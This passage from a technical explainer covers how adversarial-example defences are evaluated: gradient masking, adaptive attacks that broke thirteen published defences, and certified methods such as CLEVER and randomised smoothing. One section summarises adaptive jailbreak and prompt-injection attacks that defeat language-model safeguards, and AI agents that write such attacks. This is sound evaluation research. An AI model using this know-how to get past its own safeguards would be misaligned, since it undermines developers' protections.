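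In the one-value example of a misleading gradient, FGSM moves the picture down by the full 0.031, to a point where the slope is 20. The condition gives 0.031 × 20 + 0.031 × 20 = 1.24, which correctly shows that the attack should have continued. But the condition gives zero whenever the gradient is zero, so an attack that never moved, as on many ballot images, gets the same value as one that has reached its best result.

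Maura Pintor and colleagues automate checks of this kind with their indicators of attack failure. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes these indicators as measurements taken during a gradient-based attack to check for known faults such as vanishing gradients.

### Scoring the degree of masking

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats masking as a matter of degree and tests five cheap measures of it on CIFAR-10:

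- the average size of the input gradient
- the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make
- the error in predicting a logit by extending its gradient in a straight line
- the cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations after successive steps
- the cosine similarity between the gradient at the picture and the gradient at the nearest decision boundary, as estimated by the DeepFool attack

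The two measures that involve PGD worked best, and the one that relies on DeepFool worked worst. The table gives two of the measures and the accuracy in per cent at 8/255. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published variants of adversarial training.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | Straight-line error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
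| FGSM training after its collapse | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 3.37 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 | 2.01 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.45 | 2.97 |
| Ordinary training | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 3.85 |

The measures are most useful for Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. FGSM and PGD gave similar results on both, so comparing them did not reveal masking, but AutoAttack lowered accuracy by about 30 points more. The similarity and the straight-line error were both clearly worse than for PGD training. The fifth warning sign would also have revealed masking in both defences. When the budget doubled, PGD accuracy fell only from 73.5% to 70.0% for Adversarial Interpolation, compared with a fall from 65.0% to 37.0% for one of the leading adversarially trained networks.

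In the last row, the ordinary network scores about as badly as the collapsed one, although nobody would mistake it for a robust model. The measures seem to detect a sharply curved loss, which can occur with or without a false claim of robustness. The paper acknowledges that the scores depend on the network's architecture, and recommends comparing a model with a robust network of the same design. The two best measures also use PGD as a reference, so they may miss masking that misleads every step of PGD.

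### Planting adversarial examples

The signs and measures look for symptoms. Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack directly by changing the model so that an adversarial example must exist, then checking whether the attack finds it. For each test picture, the procedure is:

1. Create many slightly altered copies of the picture, some well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
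2. Run them through the defended network up to its last layer and record the outputs, called features.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Attack the new model with the original attack, starting from the unaltered picture.

Every edge copy is a known adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and gets a different label. The rest of the network stays the same, so whatever hid the gradient should still hide it. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer to match the original range of logits, since large logits can cause masking. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures.

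Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which were broken, either by later attacks or by the team itself. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of them, including thermometer encoding. In one evaluation, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time because a bug let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After the team fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

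Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which passed only 60% of the time. This result showed that the original attack was too weak to support the reported figures. Unlike a successful attack on the defence, it did not show how robust the model was.

The test's difficulty must be adjusted carefully. Even random guessing will find a mistake if the new decision boundary lies far from the planted examples, while a good attack may fail if the boundary lies very close to them. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version, making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then comparing the attack with the same number of random guesses.

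For example, one defence kept 32.32% accuracy under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test became harder, PGD, APGD and random guessing found fewer of the planted examples, while FAB still found them all. The test thus showed which of the three attacks was strongest without using their results on the defence itself.

Two flawed evaluations still passed the test. One was for Feature Scatter, where random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time and the researchers could not make the test harder. In the other, the attack moved pictures away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because its new model always classifies the starting picture correctly.

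An attack can also fail the test and still be useful. Four of the improved attacks failed it even though they had already broken the defences they targeted, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. Because the test replaces the last layer, it may miss masking that arises there. Defences with an unusual final step, such as a voting rule, need a version of the test that keeps that step.

### Hedge Defense, which showed none of the five signs

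Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, checked their method, Hedge Defense, for all five signs and reported that none appeared. Hedge Defense changes each picture by up to 8/255 before an adversarially trained network classifies it. It starts from a random point and takes 20 gradient steps that increase the sum of the cross-entropy losses for every class. That sum is lowest when all the classes are equally likely, so the steps move the picture towards a more confident prediction. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the loss flatter for the correct class than for the others, so the change mostly lowers the network's confidence in the attacker's wrong class. Under AutoAttack, the method raised one leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 66.16% to 72.66%.

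In the five checks, a network trained with TRADES had an accuracy of 68.21% under FGSM and 58.99% under PGD, so the iterative attack was stronger. Two black-box attacks were weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 74.71% and 73.94%. The attack with an unlimited budget always succeeded, larger budgets made attacks more successful, and random sampling gave no sign of masking.

These results are weak evidence about Hedge Defense's own gradients, because none of the main tests computed a gradient through the defence. For the PGD figure, Wu and colleagues attacked the network without the defence, then gave the resulting images to the defended model. TRADES training usually leaves a network with informative gradients, so the attack probably worked normally.

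Wu and colleagues did try attacks that took the defence into account. When they added a defensive step after each attack step, accuracy rose to more than 80%. The attacker who knew about the defence did worse than one who ignored it, much like a white-box attack losing to a black-box one. They concluded that evaluators should compute adversarial examples without the defence. A second attempt, equivalent to BPDA with the identity function, lowered another model's accuracy only from 66.38% to 65.78%, still above the 63.17% it had without the defence.

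Croce and colleagues rebuilt Hedge Defense from its published description because its code was not available. They also used BPDA, but with a stronger loss, gradients averaged over four random draws, and a five-step version of the defence inside the attack. They then tested the resulting images on the full 20-step defence. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for three adversarially trained networks.

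| Network alone | With Hedge Defense, attack on the network alone | With Hedge Defense, attack through the defence | With Hedge Defense, better attack on each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |

The defence appeared to add 3 to 9 points when the attack ignored it. When the attack accounted for it, two networks were about as robust as without it, and the third was 2 points worse. In Croce and colleagues' tests, the defence also made classification 46 times slower.

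They suspect that a detail of AutoAttack inflated some of the original results. When AutoAttack cannot fool a model, it returns the image unaltered. An evaluator who runs it on the undefended network and then tries the output on the defence is therefore testing largely on clean images. This would explain why Wu and colleagues often found PGD stronger than AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack.

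## How to test a defence with attacks designed against it

Hedge Defense showed none of the five warning signs, and only an attack designed against it revealed that it added almost no robustness. Researchers call such an attack adaptive, because the attacker designs it with full knowledge of the defence. By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, but many of these tests were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry got past all thirteen defences they attacked, most of which had already been tested adaptively by their designers.

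### Thirteen defences

The four researchers chose defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. If two defences seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They reported results for every defence they selected, so the thirteen failures were not picked from a longer list of results. Because they chose defences for variety rather than at random, the failures don't show what share of all published defences would fail.

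They used only known techniques. They offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers of every defence, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10, as percentage accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Defence | Budget | Original test | New attack | Main fault in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0 | 0.16 | Followed gradients that hold only over tiny distances |
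| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57 | under 5 | Numerically unstable loss |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 | Too few steps |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57 | 43.9 | Averaged finished perturbations instead of gradients |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50 | 32 | Took each gradient from a single random draw |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 30 | 11 | Loss that rewarded useless changes |

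The last two defences kept some accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues did not claim that the ideas behind the defences had no merit. But ME-Net's 32% accuracy is lower than the 40% or more that the same network keeps with adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the network had probably trained against an attack too weak to find its worst mistakes.

Designers often took an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this was partly because attack papers usually described only the final, successful attack and not the steps that led to it.

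Some designers also misread their own results. The network with error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, and its designers cited the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against masking. But a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture the same shade of grey, so true accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%.

### The order of an evaluation

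The advice in that study and in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) amounts to seven steps:

1. State a claim that a single successful attack could refute.
2. Run standard attacks until more effort stops lowering the accuracy.
3. Switch off parts of the defence to find out which one blocks the attack.
4. Choose a loss that increases only when the attack gets closer to its goal.
5. When computing gradients, replace the blocking part with a smooth stand-in or average over its randomness.
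6. Add transfer attacks and attacks that use no gradients.
7. Count an input as correctly classified only if every attack failed on it.

The 2019 paper also contains a checklist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the checklist's main requirements as adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and proof that the attacks have converged, and adds that AutoAttack became popular in response. AutoAttack helps with diversity and convergence, but it is a fixed suite, so it cannot meet the requirement for adaptive attacks.

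### A claim that an attack could refute

One attack can disprove the claim that a network keeps at least 50% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set against an attacker who knows its weights and can change each colour value by up to 8/255, whereas the claim that the network "is robust" is too vague to test. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The relevant goal depends on how the model is used. For example, a malware filter's owner may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

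The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the model. Random numbers generated separately for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Attackers must also keep to the limits. An attack that makes larger or different changes may show that a defence has little practical use, but it does not refute a claim about smaller changes.

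A defence's reported robustness can itself be a reason to doubt it. One of the thirteen defences reportedly kept over 75% accuracy on MNIST after an attacker changed 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. An attack designed against this defence needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

### Running standard attacks until they converge

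The ensemble-diversity defence trains several networks to differ in their predictions for the incorrect classes. Its designers tested it with many attacks, but three of the main ones were close variants of PGD, so when one fails, the others usually do too. Each of the three took ten steps, and each step was a tenth of the maximum allowed change. A colour value that started at its original level could therefore reach the maximum only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction.

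Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts per picture | 7 |
| A different attack on the remaining pictures | 5 |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0 |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so by the usual test it had converged at 10%. But the remaining pictures were still vulnerable to an attack by Brendel and Matthias Bethge. That attack starts from a misclassified picture well outside the budget and follows the boundary between classes back towards the original. PGD starts near the original and moves outwards, so the two attacks can get stuck in different places.

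### Finding the part that blocks the attack

If a standard attack still fails, the evaluator can remove parts of the defence one by one until the attack succeeds. For example, the network with error-correcting codes passed its outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm, a sequence that is numerically unstable. Leaving out the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and using the logit-margin loss, reduced accuracy from 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts for each, reduced it to below 5%.

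Complicated defences often depend on one component. One of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier, computed each class's score from three networks and four terms. Only one term varied much between classes, and a PGD attack on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Testing a defence with parts removed can also help explain why some accuracy survives an attack. ME-Net deletes random pixels, reconstructs the picture and then classifies it. The best attack on the version without adversarial training reduced accuracy to 15%. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the classifier without the reconstruction step, they could not reduce accuracy below 10%, so most of the remaining robustness probably came from the classifier itself.

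An attack may also fail because of a bug in its code. In one evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the logit margin, although the two usually differ by only a few percentage points. The code had left out the step that replaces each component of the gradient with its sign. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny when a network is confident, so without that step the attack barely changed the input.

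### A loss that matches the goal

An attack can raise its loss without getting closer to making the model misclassify the picture. One version of asymmetrical adversarial training uses a detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, or rejects the picture if that score is low. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes.

Suppose the detectors give the correct class 5 and two wrong classes 2 and 1. A change that adds 4 to every score makes them 9, 6 and 5. The attack's loss has risen from 2 to 6, but the classifier still gives the right answer, and with more confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class t and maximised

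hₜ(x′) − max{hᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t}

where hᵢ is the score from detector i. This becomes positive exactly when the classifier chooses the target. Once it did, they raised the target's score further to avoid rejection. They tried every wrong class as the target and kept the best result, which lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Defences that add dummy classes cause a similar problem. They pair each real class with a dummy class and count a prediction of the dummy as correct, so an ordinary attack can push a picture out of its real class and into the matching dummy without causing a mistake. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that AutoAttack severely overestimates the robustness of these defences. Its own attack, whose objective takes the dummy classes into account, did better with 100 steps than AutoAttack did with 4,900.

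If the defence includes a detector, the attacker has to fool the classifier without looking unusual. One of the thirteen defences added noise to each input and flagged it if the logits changed too much. PGD gave itself away by making the network far more confident than it is on ordinary pictures. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered picture xₜ from another class and searched for a change that gave the original picture nearly the same logits, by minimising

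‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z is the list of logits. The defence had reportedly detected 71.4% of adversarial examples, and it detected 17% of these. When they also averaged the gradient over the noise, it detected none. The designers had tried averaging as well, but with a loss that still rewarded excessive confidence.

### Replacing or averaging the blocking part

The usual tools for this step are BPDA and EOT, but several of the original evaluations used them incompletely. The original evaluation of ME-Net replaced the reconstruction with the identity function but used only one random set of deleted pixels per step. This attack reduced the accuracy of the version without adversarial training to 35%, while averaging each gradient over 40 sets reduced it to 15%.

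Mixup inference blends the input with several other images and averages the network's predictions. Its designers tested it by running PGD several times and averaging the finished perturbations. Averaging at the end doesn't help much if each run has followed noisy gradients to a poor result. Tramèr and colleagues averaged within each step, by differentiating through the same number of blends that the defence uses. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the network keeps without the defence.

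### Attacks that need only scores or labels

An evaluator who cannot repair a defence's gradient can use an attack that doesn't need it. A transfer attack takes the least effort, but Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best ones usually succeed less than half the time. Transfer attacks therefore can't normally refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less under attack, unless the source model is nearly identical to the target.

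Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates the gradient from the model's scores. The attacker picks a random list v in which every entry is +1 or −1, shifts the whole picture by a small amount δ in that direction and its opposite, and computes

ĝ = v · (L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)) / 2δ

The attacker averages this estimate over many random lists, takes a step, and repeats. Each list requires two queries, however many colour values the picture has.

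The estimate is noisy because every value changes at once. Suppose all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture affect the loss equally strongly. For any one value, the combined effect of the others is typically about 55 times as large as its own, so one list gives the right sign for that value's gradient only about 51% of the time. Averaging 1,000 lists, which takes 2,000 queries per step, raises this to about 72%. If an attack with a few dozen queries per step fails, that is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

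SPSA can also fail for the same reasons as a gradient attack. If a distilled network returns a probability of exactly 1 for both shifted pictures, the difference between the two probabilities is zero. If δ is too small, a defence that rounds its input may round both pictures to the same values. The loss of k-winners-take-all jumps whenever the input changes slightly, so Tramèr and colleagues measured the average slope over 20,000 random changes about as large as the budget. An attack using this average reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

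Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label, so saturated scores do not affect them. The boundary attack, which exposed masking in privately trained networks, first moves a misclassified picture towards the original until the label is about to change. It then tries small random steps sideways and inwards, keeping those that leave the label wrong. If the two pictures are 10 units apart, ten queries locate the boundary on the line between them to within about 0.01. Getting close enough to the original takes far more queries, and an attack that stops early may have found only adversarial examples outside the perturbation budget.

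Decision-based attacks can match gradient attacks when run to convergence. They do badly against randomised defences because they work at the decision boundary, where a different random draw can easily change the label. SPSA has a similar difficulty if its two queries use different draws. The ME-Net paper reported that its defence withstood both kinds of attack, but this was weak evidence because ME-Net is randomised.

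If any of these attacks succeeds, it refutes the claim, but a failed attack is informative only if the same attack, with the same number of queries, works on a similar network without the defence.

### Scoring each input by its worst result

Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks on four pictures.

| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
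| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

If the evaluator reports only the stronger attack, the robust accuracy is 50%. But a real attacker can use a different method for each picture, and the evaluator has found adversarial examples for three of the four, so the robust accuracy is at most 25%.

The combined accuracy is never higher than the lowest individual accuracy. How much lower it is depends on how many of the same pictures the attacks fool the model on. If Attack B had fooled the model on picture 1 instead of picture 3, the combined accuracy would have stayed at 50%. This is why a second attack that works differently is more useful than another version of PGD. AutoAttack combines its four attacks in this way.

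When a defence is randomised, each extra attack is also another opportunity for the model to misclassify an input by chance, so the evaluator should reclassify the saved adversarial examples with fresh random draws.

### How much effort is enough, and who should make it

Evaluators have to decide when to stop strengthening an attack. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 11% and 37% accuracy on the two versions of asymmetrical adversarial training. They reasoned that the defence and their attacks were both simple, which left little room for masking or coding errors. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They also noted that the detectors' gradients produced recognisable pictures, but this is now weaker evidence because Ensemble Everything Everywhere had the same property.

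Limited computing power often restricts how thoroughly a defence can be tested. Adversarial training for one version of ME-Net would have taken about ten years on a single processor, so that version was not tested. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test pictures and cut AutoAttack's gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40. With 2,500 pictures, chance can move the result by about two percentage points in either direction, while using fewer steps can only make a network look more robust. The paper acknowledges that the shorter attack misses some borderline pictures. This may not matter for a rough comparison, but it does when two defences are only one point apart.

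Designers should be the first to try seriously to break their defence, since they know it best, but they are badly placed to judge the result. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool", and ask designers to try as hard as they can to break what they have just built. This is difficult, as the thirteen defences show. Most of their designers had tried, but an outside team did much better with the same tools.

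Outsiders make mistakes too. The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere contained an error, which Fort found only because he could read the code. All thirteen groups of designers released their code or shared it on request. A claim of high robustness deserves much more confidence once an independent team has attacked the defence and both sides have published enough for others to check their work.

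### Automated evaluation

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences they tested. Researchers have since automated parts of the process.

Talluri's AUTO-ART (2026) screens a model before running attacks that need a lot of computation. The screen combines the stationarity condition with a quick score based on how well the network separates classes internally. Talluri reports that masking was present in 92% of the configurations the screen flagged. False alarms were therefore rare among them, but the figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screen missed.

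The quick score also ranked models much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81, so the two methods put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. This agreement cannot show that the score would expose weak defences that AutoAttack overrates. AUTO-ART's worst-case reporting is more useful. On leading models, accuracy averaged over several kinds of perturbation was 23.5 points higher than accuracy under the most damaging kind.

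Unlike a fixed program, an AI agent can in principle read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test this ability. They searched 612,495 papers for defences with public code and got 46 to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 tidier implementations from a self-study course. An agent counts as breaking a defence if its attack reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean inputs.

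The agent first gets the model to run, then makes it differentiable, then tries FGSM and finally PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research implementations. Many attempts ended because the agent could not make a step differentiable. In one case, it replaced the missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which is useless for an attack. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

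The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added stronger results.

| Agent | Course exercises broken (%) | Research code broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

Success on research code more than doubled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. These models are now several generations old and coding agents have improved a lot since, so today's figures are probably much higher. Some failures also had little to do with robustness. In the first version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow.

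The benchmark's definition of a break is rough. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so losing another half a percentage point would count as a break even though the network's robustness is real. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that a break is not conclusive evidence against a defence, because they may have run the defence with poor settings.

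However, the attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so designers can run an agent against every new defence before they publish it. If the agent breaks the defence, they avoid making a false claim, but they still need a human attacker if the agent fails.

### Language-model safeguards

Safeguards for language models try to stop jailbreaks, which make a model produce content it should refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material it reads. Developers usually test these defences with fixed lists of attacks or weak searches for attacks, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences of four types with attacks adapted to each, and also with human testers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had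 found success rates near zero. *AutoDojo* (2026) also finds that fixed tests overstate how well defences protect AI agents.

Adaptive testing is therefore still necessary here, but a failed gradient attack means less. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the numbers that represent a word, while an attacker has to swap the whole word. A swap that the gradient predicts will lower the loss by 2 might actually raise it by 1, so a search can fail even if nothing masks the gradient. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents improved on more than 30 published attacks, mostly by recombining them, even on ordinary models.

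Agents that use software tools are even harder to attack with gradients, because tool calls are not differentiable. *PIPETTE* (2026) also points out that "adaptive" can describe either an attacker who knows the defence or one who learns from repeated attempts, so evaluators should state which kind they used.

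## Robustness scores and proofs: which ones masking can fool

A failed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, however carefully the evaluator designed it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this problem with CLEVER, a score that needs no attack. It estimates the size of the smallest change that would make a model misclassify a given picture. But CLEVER relies on the model's gradients, so masking can distort it too. Other methods prove that no such change exists within a stated distance, and a valid proof holds even if the model's gradients are masked.

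### How CLEVER works

CLEVER starts from the margin, the gap between the logit of the predicted class and that of another class. The prediction changes to the other class when the margin falls below zero. If L is the steepest rate at which the margin changes anywhere near the picture, then

smallest damaging change ≥ margin / L

For example, if the margin is 2 and the steepest rate is 10, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the prediction. The steepest rate, L, is called the local Lipschitz constant.

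This inequality is a theorem, but finding L means finding the steepest point in a region with thousands of dimensions. CLEVER estimates L by sampling. It computes the size of the margin's gradient at 1,024 random points around the picture, keeps the largest value, and repeats this 500 times. Under extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, such maxima tend to follow one of three kinds of distribution. Weng and colleagues fitted the reverse Weibull distribution, the one with an upper limit, to the 500 values and used that limit as their estimate of L.

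A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of a change that fools the model. On ImageNet, CLEVER's ℓ2 score exceeded the change found by Carlini and Wagner's attack on at most 4% of images for two networks, but on 15% to 25% for Inception-v3, depending on the target class. On an MNIST network that capped its neurons' outputs, the average score for a random target was 2.57, although the attack's average change was 1.92. A neuron at its cap has a zero gradient, which may have raised the score.

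CLEVER also gave higher scores to networks trained with defensive distillation. On CIFAR-10, the average score rose by 81%, from 0.072 to 0.130, while the average change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed rose by 46%. Weng and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign that distillation made the networks more resilient.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, put a staircase function in front of an ordinary network:

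h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

Here "ceil" rounds up to the next whole number, and c is the number of steps between 0 and 1. With c = 255, the staircase only reduces the picture to the precision of an ordinary image file.

The one-dimensional cat-and-dog classifier, which changes its answer at x = 0.5, has a margin for "dog" of 10(0.5 − x), whose slope has size 10 everywhere. At x = 0.48 the margin is 0.2, so CLEVER gives 0.2/10 = 0.02, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

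With the staircase in front, 0.48 becomes 123/255, or about 0.482, and the margin is 0.18. The slope is zero at every sampled point, because a random point almost never lands on a jump. CLEVER then treats the margin as constant and returns the largest score its settings allow, which was 5 in the original experiments. But raising x by just over 0.018 takes it past 127/255, where the staircase jumps to 128/255 and the answer changes to "cat". The staircase has made the model slightly easier to fool but raised its score from 0.02 to 5.

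CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant L, and a staircase function doesn't have one. To meet this condition, Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, there is about a 0.05% chance that any of the 512,000 samples lands on one. The true L is then 10 billion, so the theorem still holds but guarantees almost nothing. Goodfellow wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and here the error comes entirely from estimating L.

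He added that computers round every number, so any function a program computes is either constant or a staircase at a fine enough scale. A saturated network can therefore get a high score in the same way, and CLEVER gives no warning of this.

### The reply

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, and samples many points around the picture, which helps it escape a small region of misleading gradients. It adds that CLEVER is meant for designers who know their own network and can use BPDA to replace the derivative of a staircase function.

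They tested this on 100 ImageNet pictures with a 121-layer network. For a random target class, the average score was 0.356 without a defence, 0.262 with colours reduced to 3 bits and 0.278 with JPEG compression. With BPDA, neither transformation raised the score.

This works for a staircase function that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that removing a known cause of masking could help, but his objection about silent failures still stands. For instance, rounding inside a vision transformer's attention layers can flatten the gradients of the logits without any obvious step for BPDA to replace.

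Masking does not always raise a CLEVER score, because the score depends on the gradient's size but not its direction. Single-step adversarial training can produce steep gradients that point the wrong way. Their steepness should lower the score, which would then understate the model's robustness.

### Interval bounds

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's prediction. An exact method would decide this for every picture, but the problem is NP-complete for ordinary networks with ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. No known method solves it efficiently in every case. Most certifiers are therefore conservative, meaning that they either prove the prediction is stable or give no answer.

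Interval bounds are the simplest example. The certifier replaces each input with the range of values an attacker could give it, then works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. For instance, a network might have inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, two ReLU neurons, and a margin that is positive when the answer is correct.

| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
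| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

At ε = 0.1, the margin cannot fall below 0.1, so no attack within the budget can succeed. At ε = 0.15, the computed range includes negative values, so the certifier is inconclusive. The prediction is still safe, because the lowest margin an attacker can reach is 0.2. The interval calculation combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but no single input can produce both, since the first needs x₁ = 0.45 and the second needs x₁ = 0.75. Such overestimates can build up from layer to layer.

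The calculation uses no gradients and does not search for adversarial examples, so masking cannot disrupt it. It even works on Goodfellow's staircase. With a budget of 0.031, an input of 0.48 can move anywhere between 0.449 and 0.511, which the staircase maps to values between 0.451 and 0.514. The margin then ranges from 0.49 down to −0.14. Because it can be negative, the certifier correctly does not certify the prediction, which CLEVER rated as extremely robust.

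The drawback of layer-by-layer methods is that they are hard to scale. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that nobody had yet made them work on networks large enough for ImageNet.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Another kind of certificate uses the same ratio as CLEVER but controls L instead of estimating it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how designers limit how much each layer can stretch a change to its input. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit L for the whole network, and the certified ℓ2 radius is

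margin / (√2 · L)

where the margin is now the gap between the two highest logits. The √2 is there because a change can lower one logit while raising the other.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness without a known L. In one example from CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

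These certificates can still fail if the software is wrong. A common method for calculating a layer's limit approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the certified radius too large, as can also happen with CLEVER. Brau and colleagues also describe a check of one published certifier that found exploitable errors. The certifier had certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

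### Randomised smoothing

Randomness alone is a weak empirical defence, but randomised smoothing uses it to prove a guarantee. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

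R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof considers the worst classifier that would still give this answer with probability p. An attacker who moves the picture by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues showed that this does most damage when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. The probability of the original answer then falls to

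Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A change of length 0.5 could reduce the majority from 90% to 61%, but could not overturn it.

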